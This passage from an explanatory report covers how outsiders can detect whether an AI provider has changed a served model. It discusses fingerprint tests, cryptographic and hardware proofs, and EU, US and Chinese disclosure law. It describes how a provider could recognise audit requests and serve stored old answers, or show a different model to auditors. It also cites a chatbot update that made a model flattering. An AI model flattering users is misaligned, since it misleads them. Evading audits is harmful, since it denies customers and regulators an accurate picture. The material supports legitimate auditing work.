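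Chance would produce the GLM-5 result less than once in a billion tries, which is strong evidence that a developer's own service had changed. Compression alone is an unlikely cause, because the test didn't flag any of nine compressed services of other models. A new system prompt is harder to rule out, because telling another model, Kimi-K2, to give approximate answers changed 20% of its answers.

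Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model five questions, 50 times each. Each question asks it to choose from a short list, such as a set of letters or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices identifies them. The method clearly separated all 240 pairings of 16 models, and an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

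It also raised false alarms when only the model's settings had changed. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits after the researchers told it to answer in lowercase, answer directly, choose evenly or reply in JSON, a structured text format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier and passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt.

### What the tests mistake for new weights

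A system prompt edit can change behaviour far more than a small weight update. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X in three incidents. Chauvin and colleagues recount in both papers that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A test of the replies on X would have detected a change each time, but it couldn't have shown that a prompt edit caused it. A monitor on xAI's API could have missed all three, because the edited prompts went to users of X.

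A test can detect or miss a change caused by a serving bug, depending on how many requests the bug affects. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before Anthropic found them. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. While it affected 0.8% of requests, someone sending one request an hour would have had one misrouted about every five days, too rarely to noticeably change an average. At 16%, the rate in the worst hour, about 4 requests in 24 would have been misrouted. That might be enough to notice, but the change would have been temporary and not caused by new weights.

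Trivial differences in formatting can mislead a test. When Zhu and colleagues checked a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the rival test that compares text character by character strongly indicated that the model was different. The service had only left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the test no longer detected a difference.

### What the tests miss

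When a company tries new weights on a small group of users, most outside testers may not see them. Suppose 5% of accounts receive a new checkpoint and each account stays in its group. A tester with one account has a 5% chance of seeing the new checkpoint, and would need 59 accounts to raise that chance to 95%. If the provider instead assigns each request at random, a single account gets responses from both checkpoints. Fang and colleagues simulated such mixtures and could reliably detect a much cheaper model once it handled between 15% and 34% of requests. Two checkpoints of the same model are much more alike, so the new one would probably have to handle a larger share to be detected.

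An adapter trained for one customer affects only that customer's outputs. An outside auditor who tests the shared model can't detect it, so the customer has to run the test.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test, because few customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token. It could answer those requests with stored logprobs from the old model or send them to the old weights. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update. Fang and colleagues make their test harder to recognise by using questions that an auditor can reword as ordinary requests and replace with a new set when needed.

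Providers can also hinder this kind of testing without trying to deceive anyone. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API. At the prices in the table, that would raise the cost of hourly logprob tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year. Border inputs did not work on two endpoints on Amazon's cloud service because those endpoints hid the model's reasoning, which contained the first tokens it wrote.

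Chat apps are the hardest products to test. They usually don't return logprobs or let users set the temperature, and they add system prompts, memory and web search to the conversation. A tester could open a new account, switch off memory and paste in factual questions by hand. Fang and colleagues showed that a similar method works for coding tools. They sent questions through Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex with the tools' long system prompts in place, and all four combinations of tool and model matched their references. But a test that is so insensitive to added prompts will also miss a modest retraining. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which existed only in ChatGPT, might have left most factual answers unchanged while making the model far more flattering.

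### Telling a loop from occasional releases

Distinguishing one large update from many small ones requires tracking the model over time rather than comparing it on two dates. The table illustrates this with invented daily averages for the logprob of one token.

| What happens | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only serving noise | -2.00 | -2.02 | -1.99 | -2.01 | -2.00 | -2.01 |
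| One release on day 4 | -2.00 | -2.01 | -2.00 | -2.31 | -2.30 | -2.30 |
| A retraining loop | -2.00 | -2.06 | -2.11 | -2.19 | -2.24 | -2.31 |

A release produces one jump between two stable periods, while a loop of repeated updates moves the model further from its starting point over time. That distance may not grow linearly, because successive updates can pull in different directions. If 34 updates in a week were equal steps in unrelated directions, the model would end up about 6 steps from where it began instead of 34.

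Chauvin and colleagues' live monitoring rule would be bad at finding a loop. It flags a jump that is large compared with recent variation, but if the weights change every five hours, the recent variation already includes the updates. A tester looking for a loop should compare each day's results with a fixed reference as well as with the previous day's.

The tester must also sample several times between model changes. If the model is updated every five hours, one request an hour gives five replies per checkpoint, fewer than the ten used on each side of the laboratory test. Twenty requests an hour would give 100 per checkpoint and cost less than $3 a year at the price in the table. That would be enough to see whether the logprobs stay level for a few hours and then shift at regular times. Daily changes in server load can also cause regular shifts, but these should reverse each day, whereas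 logprobs would rarely return to their old values after a weight update.

Border inputs, where the model's most likely next tokens are tied, could serve as a second check. A tie that has broken is little help in detecting later updates, so a tester would have to find new ones every day and record how long each lasted. Most ties would break on the same day if the model changed only in occasional releases, but a few at a time if it were updated continually.

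*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to what a tester would need. It regularly sends a fixed set of prompts, measures how far the distribution of answers has moved, and combines the evidence from successive rounds to identify changes and the stable periods between them. Stable periods of months suggest occasional releases, while periods of a few hours would suggest a loop that keeps updating the model.

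However, short stable periods don't prove that a model was retrained. Leshin and colleagues monitored the same model on several providers and found that its stability differed substantially between providers and over time within a single provider. They list caching, routing and hardware among the possible causes. Serving also affects which prompts are border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues found that a prompt with a tie on one provider had only 2.4 times the usual odds of having a tie on another provider of the same model.

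None of these tests has been tried on a product known to retrain every few hours. Composer was the obvious choice in spring 2026, when Cursor said it was releasing several checkpoints a day. Detecting its five-hourly updates would have shown that the method works on a real training loop and how large the updates are. Without such a trial, it is unclear whether a test developed on models with up to 9 billion weights would detect a single live update to a model with a trillion. Cassano's remark that the live loop takes very large steps is a reason to expect it would.

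### Recent events as a sign

A simpler test is to ask a model about events that happened after its release. Correct answers might mean that someone has retrained it. In a chat app this is weak evidence, because the answers may come from a web search or the system prompt. Correct answers through an API with no search tool and no hidden prompt would be much better evidence of new weights.

The tester would have to choose events whose outcomes were hard to guess. If a model without the information had a 10% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, it would average 4 correct answers and get 12 or more less than once in 1,000 tries. To check that a high score doesn't just reflect good guessing, the tester could put the same questions to an older open-weight model that can't have seen the news.

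A model's ignorance of recent events is much weaker evidence about whether its weights have changed. Cursor's loops trained models on whether programmers accepted suggestions or kept edits, which teaches a model how to behave but very little about the news. Such a model could change several times a day and still not know who won last month's election. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also included fresher data, so asking about recent events might have revealed that the weights were new, but not that user ratings had helped shape them.

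## What providers offer as proof that a model is unchanged

Customers would need fewer outside tests if providers could prove that a model had not changed. Most providers offer only a written promise about which model a name refers to. Cryptography and secure hardware can support stronger claims, but they are more expensive or require customers to trust new parties.

### Promises about names

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all use both pinned snapshots and aliases, but they mark the difference in incompatible ways.

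| Company | Name that should stay fixed | Name that may move | Promise about the fixed name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-6 | claude-sonnet-4-5 | No update to "the weights or configuration" |
| OpenAI | gpt-6-astra | chat-latest | Customers can "lock in a specific version" |
| Google | gemini-3.5-flash | gemini-flash-latest | Stable models "usually don't change" |
| xAI | Model name plus a date | Model name alone, or with "-latest" | The model "will not be updated" |

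So an undated name can refer to a fixed version at Anthropic and to a changing one at xAI. xAI recommends names that switch to newer versions for most customers because they bring new features automatically. According to xAI's *Release Notes*, the company pointed grok-voice-latest to a new voice model on 14 October 2026, and software that used the name switched without customers doing anything. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name. It says its stable models "usually" don't change, but doesn't explain when they might.

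OpenAI has changed how models behave under fixed names. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the names and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. In March it had updated GPT-5.4's image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers. An image encoder is usually a neural network with its own weights, but OpenAI didn't state whether the update changed any of them. When it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February, however, it stated, "Model and model weights are unchanged."

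OpenAI sometimes offers no dated alternative either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for that model, lists gpt-6-astra as its only snapshot.

Anthropic tells customers that if a model behaves differently under the same name, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. That is plausible, since bugs in its serving systems had this effect in 2025, but customers can't confirm it from the name. The newest models are also harder to check from outside. GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs and doesn't let customers set the temperature, and xAI's models from Grok 4.20 onward don't return logprobs even when customers request them.

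Chat apps usually don't show a model's version. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, the menu entry stayed the same. If hundreds of millions of chat users could choose fixed versions, providers would have to keep many old models loaded on servers and would find it harder to try new ones on small groups.

ChatGPT's closest equivalent to a version label is chat-latest, a name in OpenAI's API for a model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI has said it will regularly update this model, and OpenAI's *Chat Latest* recommends a different one for finished products. OpenAI's changelog lists new versions on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, 23 to 62 days apart. Willison (2025) called an earlier alias of this kind, chatgpt-4o-latest, risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning.

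### OpenAI's system fingerprint

In November 2023 OpenAI began adding a short code, system_fingerprint, to some API replies. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) explains that it identifies the "current combination of model weights, infrastructure, and other configuration options". Customers could also set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes. If two identical requests used the same seed and returned the same fingerprint, the answers should mostly match.

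In its own demonstration, OpenAI sent the same request five times with the same seed and a temperature of 0. All five replies carried the same fingerprint, but they contained four different texts.

A new fingerprint doesn't show that the weights changed, because the fingerprint also depends on infrastructure and the customer's own settings. OpenAI expected to update its numerical configuration a few times a year, but one model could have several fingerprints at once. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported up to half a dozen fingerprints from a hundred identical calls, possibly because different groups of servers had different configurations. Someone looking for an update would therefore have to collect dozens of fingerprints on each date and compare the sets.

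OpenAI's current API reference, *Create chat completion*, still lists the fingerprint field but marks both it and the seed as deprecated, which usually means a company plans to drop a feature. The sample reply omits the fingerprint. Even when the field was in regular use, customers had to trust OpenAI to change the fingerprint whenever it changed the model.

### Publishing a hash of the weights

A provider can commit to one set of weights by publishing a hash, a short code that a fixed formula computes from a file. A toy formula might write three one-digit weights side by side as a single number and take the remainder after dividing by 97. Weights of 3, 1 and 4 make 314, which leaves 23. Changing the last weight to 5 gives 24, so the change is detectable. But weights of 4, 1 and 1 also leave 23, so a provider could switch to those without changing the hash. A modern hash function such as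 SHA-256 has about $10^{77}$ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that such a commitment must be binding, so that the provider can't later present a different model as the original, and hiding, so that outsiders learn nothing about the weights. Mixing a secret random number into the calculation hides the weights. Without it, a rival who suspected that a company was serving an unmodified open-weight model could hash that model and check for a match.

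The paper gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit and then answers its customers with a different model. A published hash doesn't prevent this, because the company can leave the audited model's hash on its website while its servers run something else. Checking the file on the server isn't always enough either, since an operator can add knowledge inside the rounding gaps of a compressed model without changing its file. Customers also need evidence that the audited weights produced the answer they received.

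### Secure hardware

The secure processors that Google uses for Gboard can prove to a phone what program they are running. This process, called remote attestation, can also provide evidence about a chatbot's server. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that this shows only what software the machine started with, and that customers must still trust the manufacturer. NVIDIA's Blackwell processors extend the protection to the chips that run the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how these processors release their encryption keys only after the checks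 succeed.

Approved software could still load the wrong weights, so the proof has to cover the weights too. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a research design in which protected software hashes the weights and signs the hash. A second signed statement links the model, the input and the output, so an outsider can check which weights produced a particular answer. To save time, the software hashes the weights only once, at startup. If it allowed an operator to overwrite weights in memory, as Cursor's servers do, that hash would be out of date after the first update. An auditor would need to read the approved program to make sure it either prevents such changes or hashes the weights again after each one.

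Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too large for a phone. Apple lists the servers' software in a public log, and an iPhone sends a request only to a server whose attested software appears there. Apple designed the system to protect privacy, though, and a new log entry doesn't by itself show whether a model's weights changed.

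Attestation slows models only slightly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. The larger problem is that engineers designed the secure hardware environments it relies on to withstand hostile software, such as a compromised operating system, while a model provider that owns its machines can also tamper with them physically. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the approach doesn't cover Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic serves Claude on both, as well as on NVIDIA's processors.

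### Proving each answer mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a provider show that an answer came from the weights it committed to, without revealing those weights. The customer doesn't have to trust any hardware. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it.

Suppose a server multiplies a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports a result with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To check it, the customer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. The customer multiplies the second table by them to get 17 and 23, then multiplies the first table by those to get 63 and 143. Multiplying the reported result by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so the result passes. If the server had reported 51 instead of 50, the last number would be 145 and the check would fail. For two 4,096 × 4,096 tables, the full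 multiplication takes about 69 billion steps and the check about 50 million.

Real proofs use more elaborate versions of this idea, so the customer can check against the commitment without seeing the weights. They must also cover operations other than multiplication. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the function that turns the model's internal scores into proportions took 56% to 64% of the proving time on models with just over a billion weights.

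Proving is still much slower than answering:

- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, on Llama-2-7B. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check.
- FlashProve needed 71 to 93 times as long per processor as an ordinary server takes to read the prompt, according to *FlashProve-Next*.
- *Sable* (2026), published in November, reports a proof that takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covers. One sequence of about 4,000 tokens took 92 seconds.

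zkLLMPoT is a system for proving how a model was trained, which includes proving ordinary passes through the network. The largest model in its tests had 13 billion weights, and proving the part of the computation it covers took 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens. Proving time grew only 8.3-fold when the number of weights grew 104-fold, which is encouraging, but the model behind Composer 2 is 80 times larger than the largest model tested.

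*FlashProve-Next* points out that existing proofs usually cover a version of the model that calculates with integers. Ordinary servers use rounded decimals, so they can choose a different token, especially in long texts or when two tokens are almost tied. An honest provider would then be unable to produce a proof for its own answer.

A provider could prove only a random sample of answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its reference model and returns a commitment to the model's internal scores with every answer. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only after receiving the answer, when the provider can no longer choose different weights. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as an answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds about 5% to the total computation. If a provider secretly used other weights for one request in ten, 44 random audits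 would have a 99% chance of including at least one such request. But the proof measures how far the scores are from the reference model's, and a threshold loose enough to accept normal compression might also accept a small retraining.

*Towards Verifiable AI* reduces the computation needed for a proof by checking only randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, and verifying a proof took 12.4 milliseconds. However, the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and the provider has to reveal the weights along each checked path.

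### When anyone can hold the file

Customers of open-weight models can check much more for themselves. They can download the file, hash it and compare the hash with the developer's. They can then run the same prompt with the same seed as a hosting company and see whether the tokens match, allowing for a few mismatches where two tokens were nearly tied. *FlashProve-Next* notes that this kind of check works only if the customer has the weights, the full text the model processed and the seed. A customer missing any of these can still make statistical comparisons with the host's answers.

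A downloaded copy also stays the same whatever the developer does later, so a customer who runs it on their own machines doesn't need proof from anyone else. Running a model this way is practical if it has 8 billion weights but expensive if it has a trillion. Customers can't do this with a private model, even if it was built on an open one. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, for example, but Cursor hasn't released the Composer weights it trained from that model.

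### A public log of every version

A provider that updates its model every few hours can't promise fixed weights, but it could prove which version produced each answer. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes combining attested servers with a commitment to the checkpoint and a signed log of changes. The proposal also covers the rules for sampling and filtering, which Anthropic leaves out of its promise about fixed models. If each log entry includes the hash of the one before it, altering an old entry changes every later hash. Outsiders would need to keep copies to prevent the provider from showing different logs to different customers.

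The log would take up only about 56 kilobytes a year, since a five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 versions and each hash is 32 bytes. Computing the hashes takes more work. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) suggests reusing earlier results for the parts of a model that haven't changed. That would work well when a provider replaces only an adapter. But if training changed 2% of the stored values, spread evenly, a block of 1,000 values would have about two chances in a billion of staying the same, so the provider would have to hash almost everything again. Even then, at two gigabytes a second, one processor core could hash a terabyte in about eight minutes, and 100 cores could do it in about five seconds.

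It is harder to prove that the servers load only the versions in the log. Each server would have to attest to its weights after every swap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally hash the weights in their own memory and sign the result, which could also reveal unlisted weights on a server. However, the paper proposes this for training runs and estimates that the technology is one to five years away.

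If a provider logged which model version produced each answer, a company that had tested its software on version 812 could see that today's answers came from version 847 and test again. If the provider also kept the old checkpoints, an auditor could rerun the prompt behind a disputed answer on the version that produced it. The log wouldn't show whether version 847 was better or safer, but it would show how often the weights change, which most chatbot companies don't currently publish.

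## What the law requires developers to disclose about updates

The main AI laws in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to disclose an update when it is large enough, and the developer usually decides whether it is. They don't require developers to publish a log of a model's versions. This works for a company that releases a few big updates a year, but a company that retrains its model every few hours could change it a great deal over a year without making any single update large enough to report.

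### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

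An exception applies to systems that keep learning after release. Under *Article 43.4*, as the compliance site myctrl.tools reproduces it, a change to such a system is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. According to *Recital 128* on the European Commission's website, the provider must also have assessed the change during the conformity assessment.

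Suppose a company sells a credit-scoring model that retrains every night on new repayment records. Under its plan, the model's inputs stay the same, and the company rejects any new version whose approval rates for men and women differ by more than three percentage points. The model can then change every night without a new assessment. Adding applicants' social media posts as an input would fall outside the plan and probably require a new assessment.

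The Act also requires providers to limit feedback loops like those in recommendation systems. For example, a credit model that wrongly rejects applicants from one district gets no data showing that they would have repaid.

The public would see little of this. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses the system itself, keeps the documentation for ten years, and shows it to national authorities on request. An EU database will list most of these systems, but not each retraining.

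If a provider makes ten small adjustments that were not in its plan, the Act's definition of substantial modification leaves open whether to judge them one by one or together. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists substantial modification among the Act's unclear concepts. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on it, according to the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

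An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's markup, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fall mainly under the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and aren't high-risk merely because someone might ask them to rank job applicants. These rules have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date, show it to the AI Office on request, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. A model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider has further duties, including notifying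 the Commission within two weeks, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* explains.

Under the Act, later changes by a model's original provider, including retraining, are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The provider therefore doesn't have to repeat the formalities for a new checkpoint, but it does have to keep the documentation up to date.

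Providers must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. In the Commission's template, they report whether that content included users' interactions with the model. A provider that continues training on new data after release should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference. This summary is the only disclosure under EU law that would show the public that a chatbot had been trained on its users' conversations, though it wouldn't show how often the provider deployed new weights.

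Most large developers have also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps providers show they comply with the Act, though Meta refused. Signatories promise to revise a model's documentation when they release an updated version, and to keep the old documentation for ten years. For a model with systemic risk, they also send the AI Office a safety report, which they must revise if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's abilities. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new report and the risk assessment behind it before releasing the change.

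The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a replacement is about to be released. This applies however small each update is, so it covers gradual change. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

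According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that retrains someone else's model, as Cursor did when it built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that if the company can't estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

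Whether a loop of updates would reach the threshold depends on whether they are counted separately or together. Suppose the original model took $3\times10^{24}$ operations to train, so the threshold is $10^{24}$, and an update taking $10^{21}$ operations runs every five hours. Each update uses a thousandth of the threshold, but together they would pass it in about seven months. The test refers to the computing used for "the modification", which doesn't settle whether 1,000 updates in a row are one modification or 1,000.

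### Three American states

California was the first US state to require safety disclosures from developers of the most powerful models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

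A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model built with $6\times10^{25}$ operations could therefore become a frontier model through updates alone. At $10^{22}$ operations per update and one update every five hours, this would take 4,000 updates, or a little over two years. Composer is probably well below the threshold, because open-weight models like the one it is built on have generally taken far less computing. The law may therefore not cover Composer at all, even though its live training loop is the best documented of any large language model.

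The report SB 53 requires must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The report does not have to describe the training method or what changed since the last version. If SB 53 had applied to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI could have produced a complete report without mentioning thumbs ratings or flattery.

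SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. That decision depends heavily on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison, and the law doesn't specify one. Suppose a company reports any change of more than two points on a test of dangerous abilities, and updates its model every five hours, adding 0.01 points each time. If it compares each update with the checkpoint before it, no update ever requires a new report, even though the model gains 17.5 points in a year. If it compares each update with the last version it reported on, it needs a new report about every six weeks.

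Frameworks published so far give developers wide discretion over testing updates. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to a full risk assessment at least once a year and says that it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. It gives no criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. If Musk kept his promise of weekly upgrades to Grok, xAI could release about 52 versions between full assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves both SB 53 and the EU Code, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". That allows OpenAI to test updates after release but doesn't commit it to testing each one.

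The law also exempts a model that a developer shares with others mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company that continuously trains a model on users' reactions could claim that it releases each checkpoint for evaluation, because it uses those reactions to train the next one. This argument looks weak when people use the model for their ordinary work, but it is stronger for a small A/B test.

An older California law may lead to more disclosure about updates. It requires developers to publicly document their training data before releasing a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. SB 53 leaves that term undefined, but this law defines it as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, expressly including retraining and fine-tuning. Developers must also disclose whether data collection is ongoing. A company running a loop might therefore have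 to disclose that it is still collecting training data, but if each update makes only a small difference, it could again argue that none is material.

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's trigger without defining it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they decide that a model is substantially modified. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office could be the first to settle what counts as substantial, if its powers extend that far.

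Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a framework from 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. An auditor could ask why a company treated 1,750 updates as minor. But the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the law does not define "substantial", so the auditor would have to rely mainly on the company's own test.

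The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states' laws together set a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

All three states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. These reports are confidential. Critical safety incidents include events such as physical harm after someone tampers with the weights, but would not normally include a chatbot becoming too agreeable after an update.

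### Medical devices: approving the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for software that changes after approval. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without new clearance.

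Under the FDA's guidance, developers should submit a description of the planned changes, how they will develop and test them, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. For example, a company selling software that spots strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each version to find at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. A version that met both requirements could go to hospitals without a new application, but one that found only 90% of the strokes could not. Using the software to look for tumours would be a new purpose and need its own clearance.

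For changes outside a plan, the FDA also tells manufacturers to compare a device with the version it last cleared and to consider the combined effect of everything they have changed since. Twenty small changes that each looked harmless can therefore together require clearance. State lawmakers could have resolved much of the uncertainty in SB 53 with a similar sentence.

The public can usually read a summary of the FDA's decision, which should mention the plan. The guidance also recommends telling users in the device's labelling what has changed. Neither the summary nor the labelling is a complete public record of the weights.

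The method is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a stroke detector. A stroke detector does one job, and doctors can establish the right answer for each test scan. A plan for a chatbot would need acceptable limits for medical advice, code, refusals, flattery and much else, and it would protect users only from faults its tests measured. A plan built from the tests OpenAI was using in April 2025 would probably have allowed the flattering GPT-4o update.

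### China's filing rules

China requires AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms require providers to report changes to the filed details within ten working days. Rules from 2023 extended the filing procedure to generative AI services. The authorities publish lists of registered services.

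Retraining doesn't obviously change the filed details if the service keeps its name, purpose and type of algorithm. A 2024 technical standard asks providers to repeat the security assessment themselves after an important update to the model. As in California, the provider decides which updates are important, and a long series of minor ones may never qualify.

### A chatbot updated every five hours

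Suppose a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue uses more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a chatbot, then retrains it on user feedback and releases new weights every five hours, about 1,750 times a year. The table covers the case where all the laws are in force and the developer considers each update minor.

| Law | Duty triggered by one update | Who else learns about the updates | What the public sees |
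|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | None, unless the company markets the chatbot for a high-risk use | National authorities, on request | Nothing about the loop |
| EU, general-purpose models | Keep the documentation current | AI Office, at least every six months if the company signed the Code | Whether users' conversations were training data |
| California SB 53 | None | Nobody | The launch report and the company's test for reporting later versions |
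| New York RAISE Act | None | Nobody | The same, with a more detailed test |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | An auditor, every year | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| FDA, if the chatbot is a medical device | None, if the approved plan covers it | FDA, through the plan | A summary of the plan, and changes in the labelling |
| China | None, if the filed details stay the same | Nobody | That the service has registered |

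Someone who collected all these documents might learn that the developer trains on conversations, but no disclosure rule would require it to reveal the five-hour schedule. The developer could also describe the loop in its launch report and treat every later checkpoint as part of the model already described. That would resemble the FDA's approach, except that no regulator would have approved the plan.

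The developer might tell people more than the law requires, as OpenAI has promised to do for updates to ChatGPT. Misleading the public about catastrophic risk would break the state laws, but not mentioning a small update probably wouldn't count as misleading.

### Whether the duties should be stricter

Developers have an incentive to call their own updates minor. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, concludes that companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers. The GPT-4o update shows that a change its developer expects to be subtle can go badly wrong. These are good reasons for a law to count small updates together and require companies to record every one.

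The usual objection to stricter duties is that they would slow safety fixes. If the law had required a week of testing before any change, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and hundreds of millions of people would have used it for another week. A company that discovers a way to get weapons instructions out of its model also wants to retrain it quickly, without publishing details that would help attackers use the same method elsewhere.

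Anthropic has argued for "flexible, lightweight requirements", under which developers would update their published safety documents when they substantially modified a model. California's lawmakers also moved towards lighter rules as they revised SB 53. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the revisions simplified the disclosure requirements and, among other changes, removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

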